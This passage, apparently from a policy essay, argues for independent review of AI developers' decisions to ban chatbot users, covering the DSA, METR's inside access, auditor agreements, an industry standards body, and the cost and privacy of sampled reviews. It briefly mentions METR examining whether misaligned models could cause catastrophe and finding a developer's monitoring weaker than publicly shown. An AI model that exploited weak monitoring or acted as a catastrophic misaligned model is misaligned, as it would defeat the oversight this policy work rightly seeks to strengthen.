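No AI company seems to have an equivalent of Meta's Oversight Board to review bans on chatbot users, but members of that Board want AI companies to accept something like it. In October 2026, the Board told AI developers in its *Open Letter* (2026) that their technology needs independent oversight. Nossel makes a similar case in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* about the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, though her criticism concerns the model's conduct more than decisions about users' accounts. The Board's members have an interest in the outcome, because the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, as Bell (2026) notes in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

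ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA will soon subject it to some outside checking. How much this reveals about bans will depend on how much of ChatGPT OpenAI and the Commission treat as part of the search engine. OpenAI could assess only the risks of search results and leave out conversations that never used search, such as the thriller writer's request for threatening letters. X's treatment of Grok shows how much such a choice can exclude. Anthropic has far fewer EU users and doesn't face these duties for Claude.

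Both developers have given outsiders unusual access to their models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to its employees', and that it couldn't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. The published work from such arrangements mostly concerns what the models might do, rather than the developers' decisions to ban users. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, examined whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe.

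The review did show that inside access is useful, because material that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An evaluator with similar access to enforcement records might find an equally large difference between published ban totals and actual practice. That evaluator would need a different brief, and probably staff who know more about moderation than about testing models.

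Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Those standards may determine whether auditors check only how a company manages dangerous models or also how it decides which users to ban.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel the firms that fund it. A similar body could require every member to have a random sample of its bans reviewed in the same way, which would make members' error rates comparable. A body that only set safety standards for new models would leave enforcement unchanged.

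### Cost, privacy and independence

A board that heard individual appeals would reveal little for the money. If an outside panel decided one in 8,600 of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals from early 2026, the rate of Meta's Oversight Board in 2024, it would settle about 46 cases. Each might matter to the person involved, but 46 hand-picked cases couldn't show whether Anthropic wrongly bans people more often in one language than in another.

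Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 bans would reveal more, and at half an hour each it would take one person only about three months. Even that expense could strain a small developer, so a law might apply only to developers with more than a certain number of users. The panel could still hear a few appeals about rules that reviewers interpret differently, such as the ban on "needless" cruelty to Claude.

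Privacy is a more serious objection to outside review for chatbots than for social platforms, where disputed posts are often public. A user who appeals can agree to let an outsider read her chats, but people in a random sample haven't been asked, and some will have written about their health or marriages. Even if the developer removed names and let reviewers read the chats only on its own computers, a detailed conversation might still identify someone. The law would also bar most outside reviewers from seeing some material, such as images of child abuse.

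Developers could also undermine a reviewer they pay by choosing a friendly one, narrowing its brief or declining to renew its contract. A trust like the one that funds the Oversight Board reduces the risk of non-renewal while its money lasts. A regulator could go further by appointing the reviewer and charging the developer for the work.

Independent funding is of little use if a review body can't get evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is independent of the platforms it judges, but they rarely sent it enough content to review an account suspension. A body reviewing chatbot bans would need a right to see the chats, the classifier's flags and the reviewers' notes, and developers that failed to supply them would need to face a penalty. The body should also draw its own sample of bans, because a developer choosing the sample could leave out the bans it most wanted to hide.
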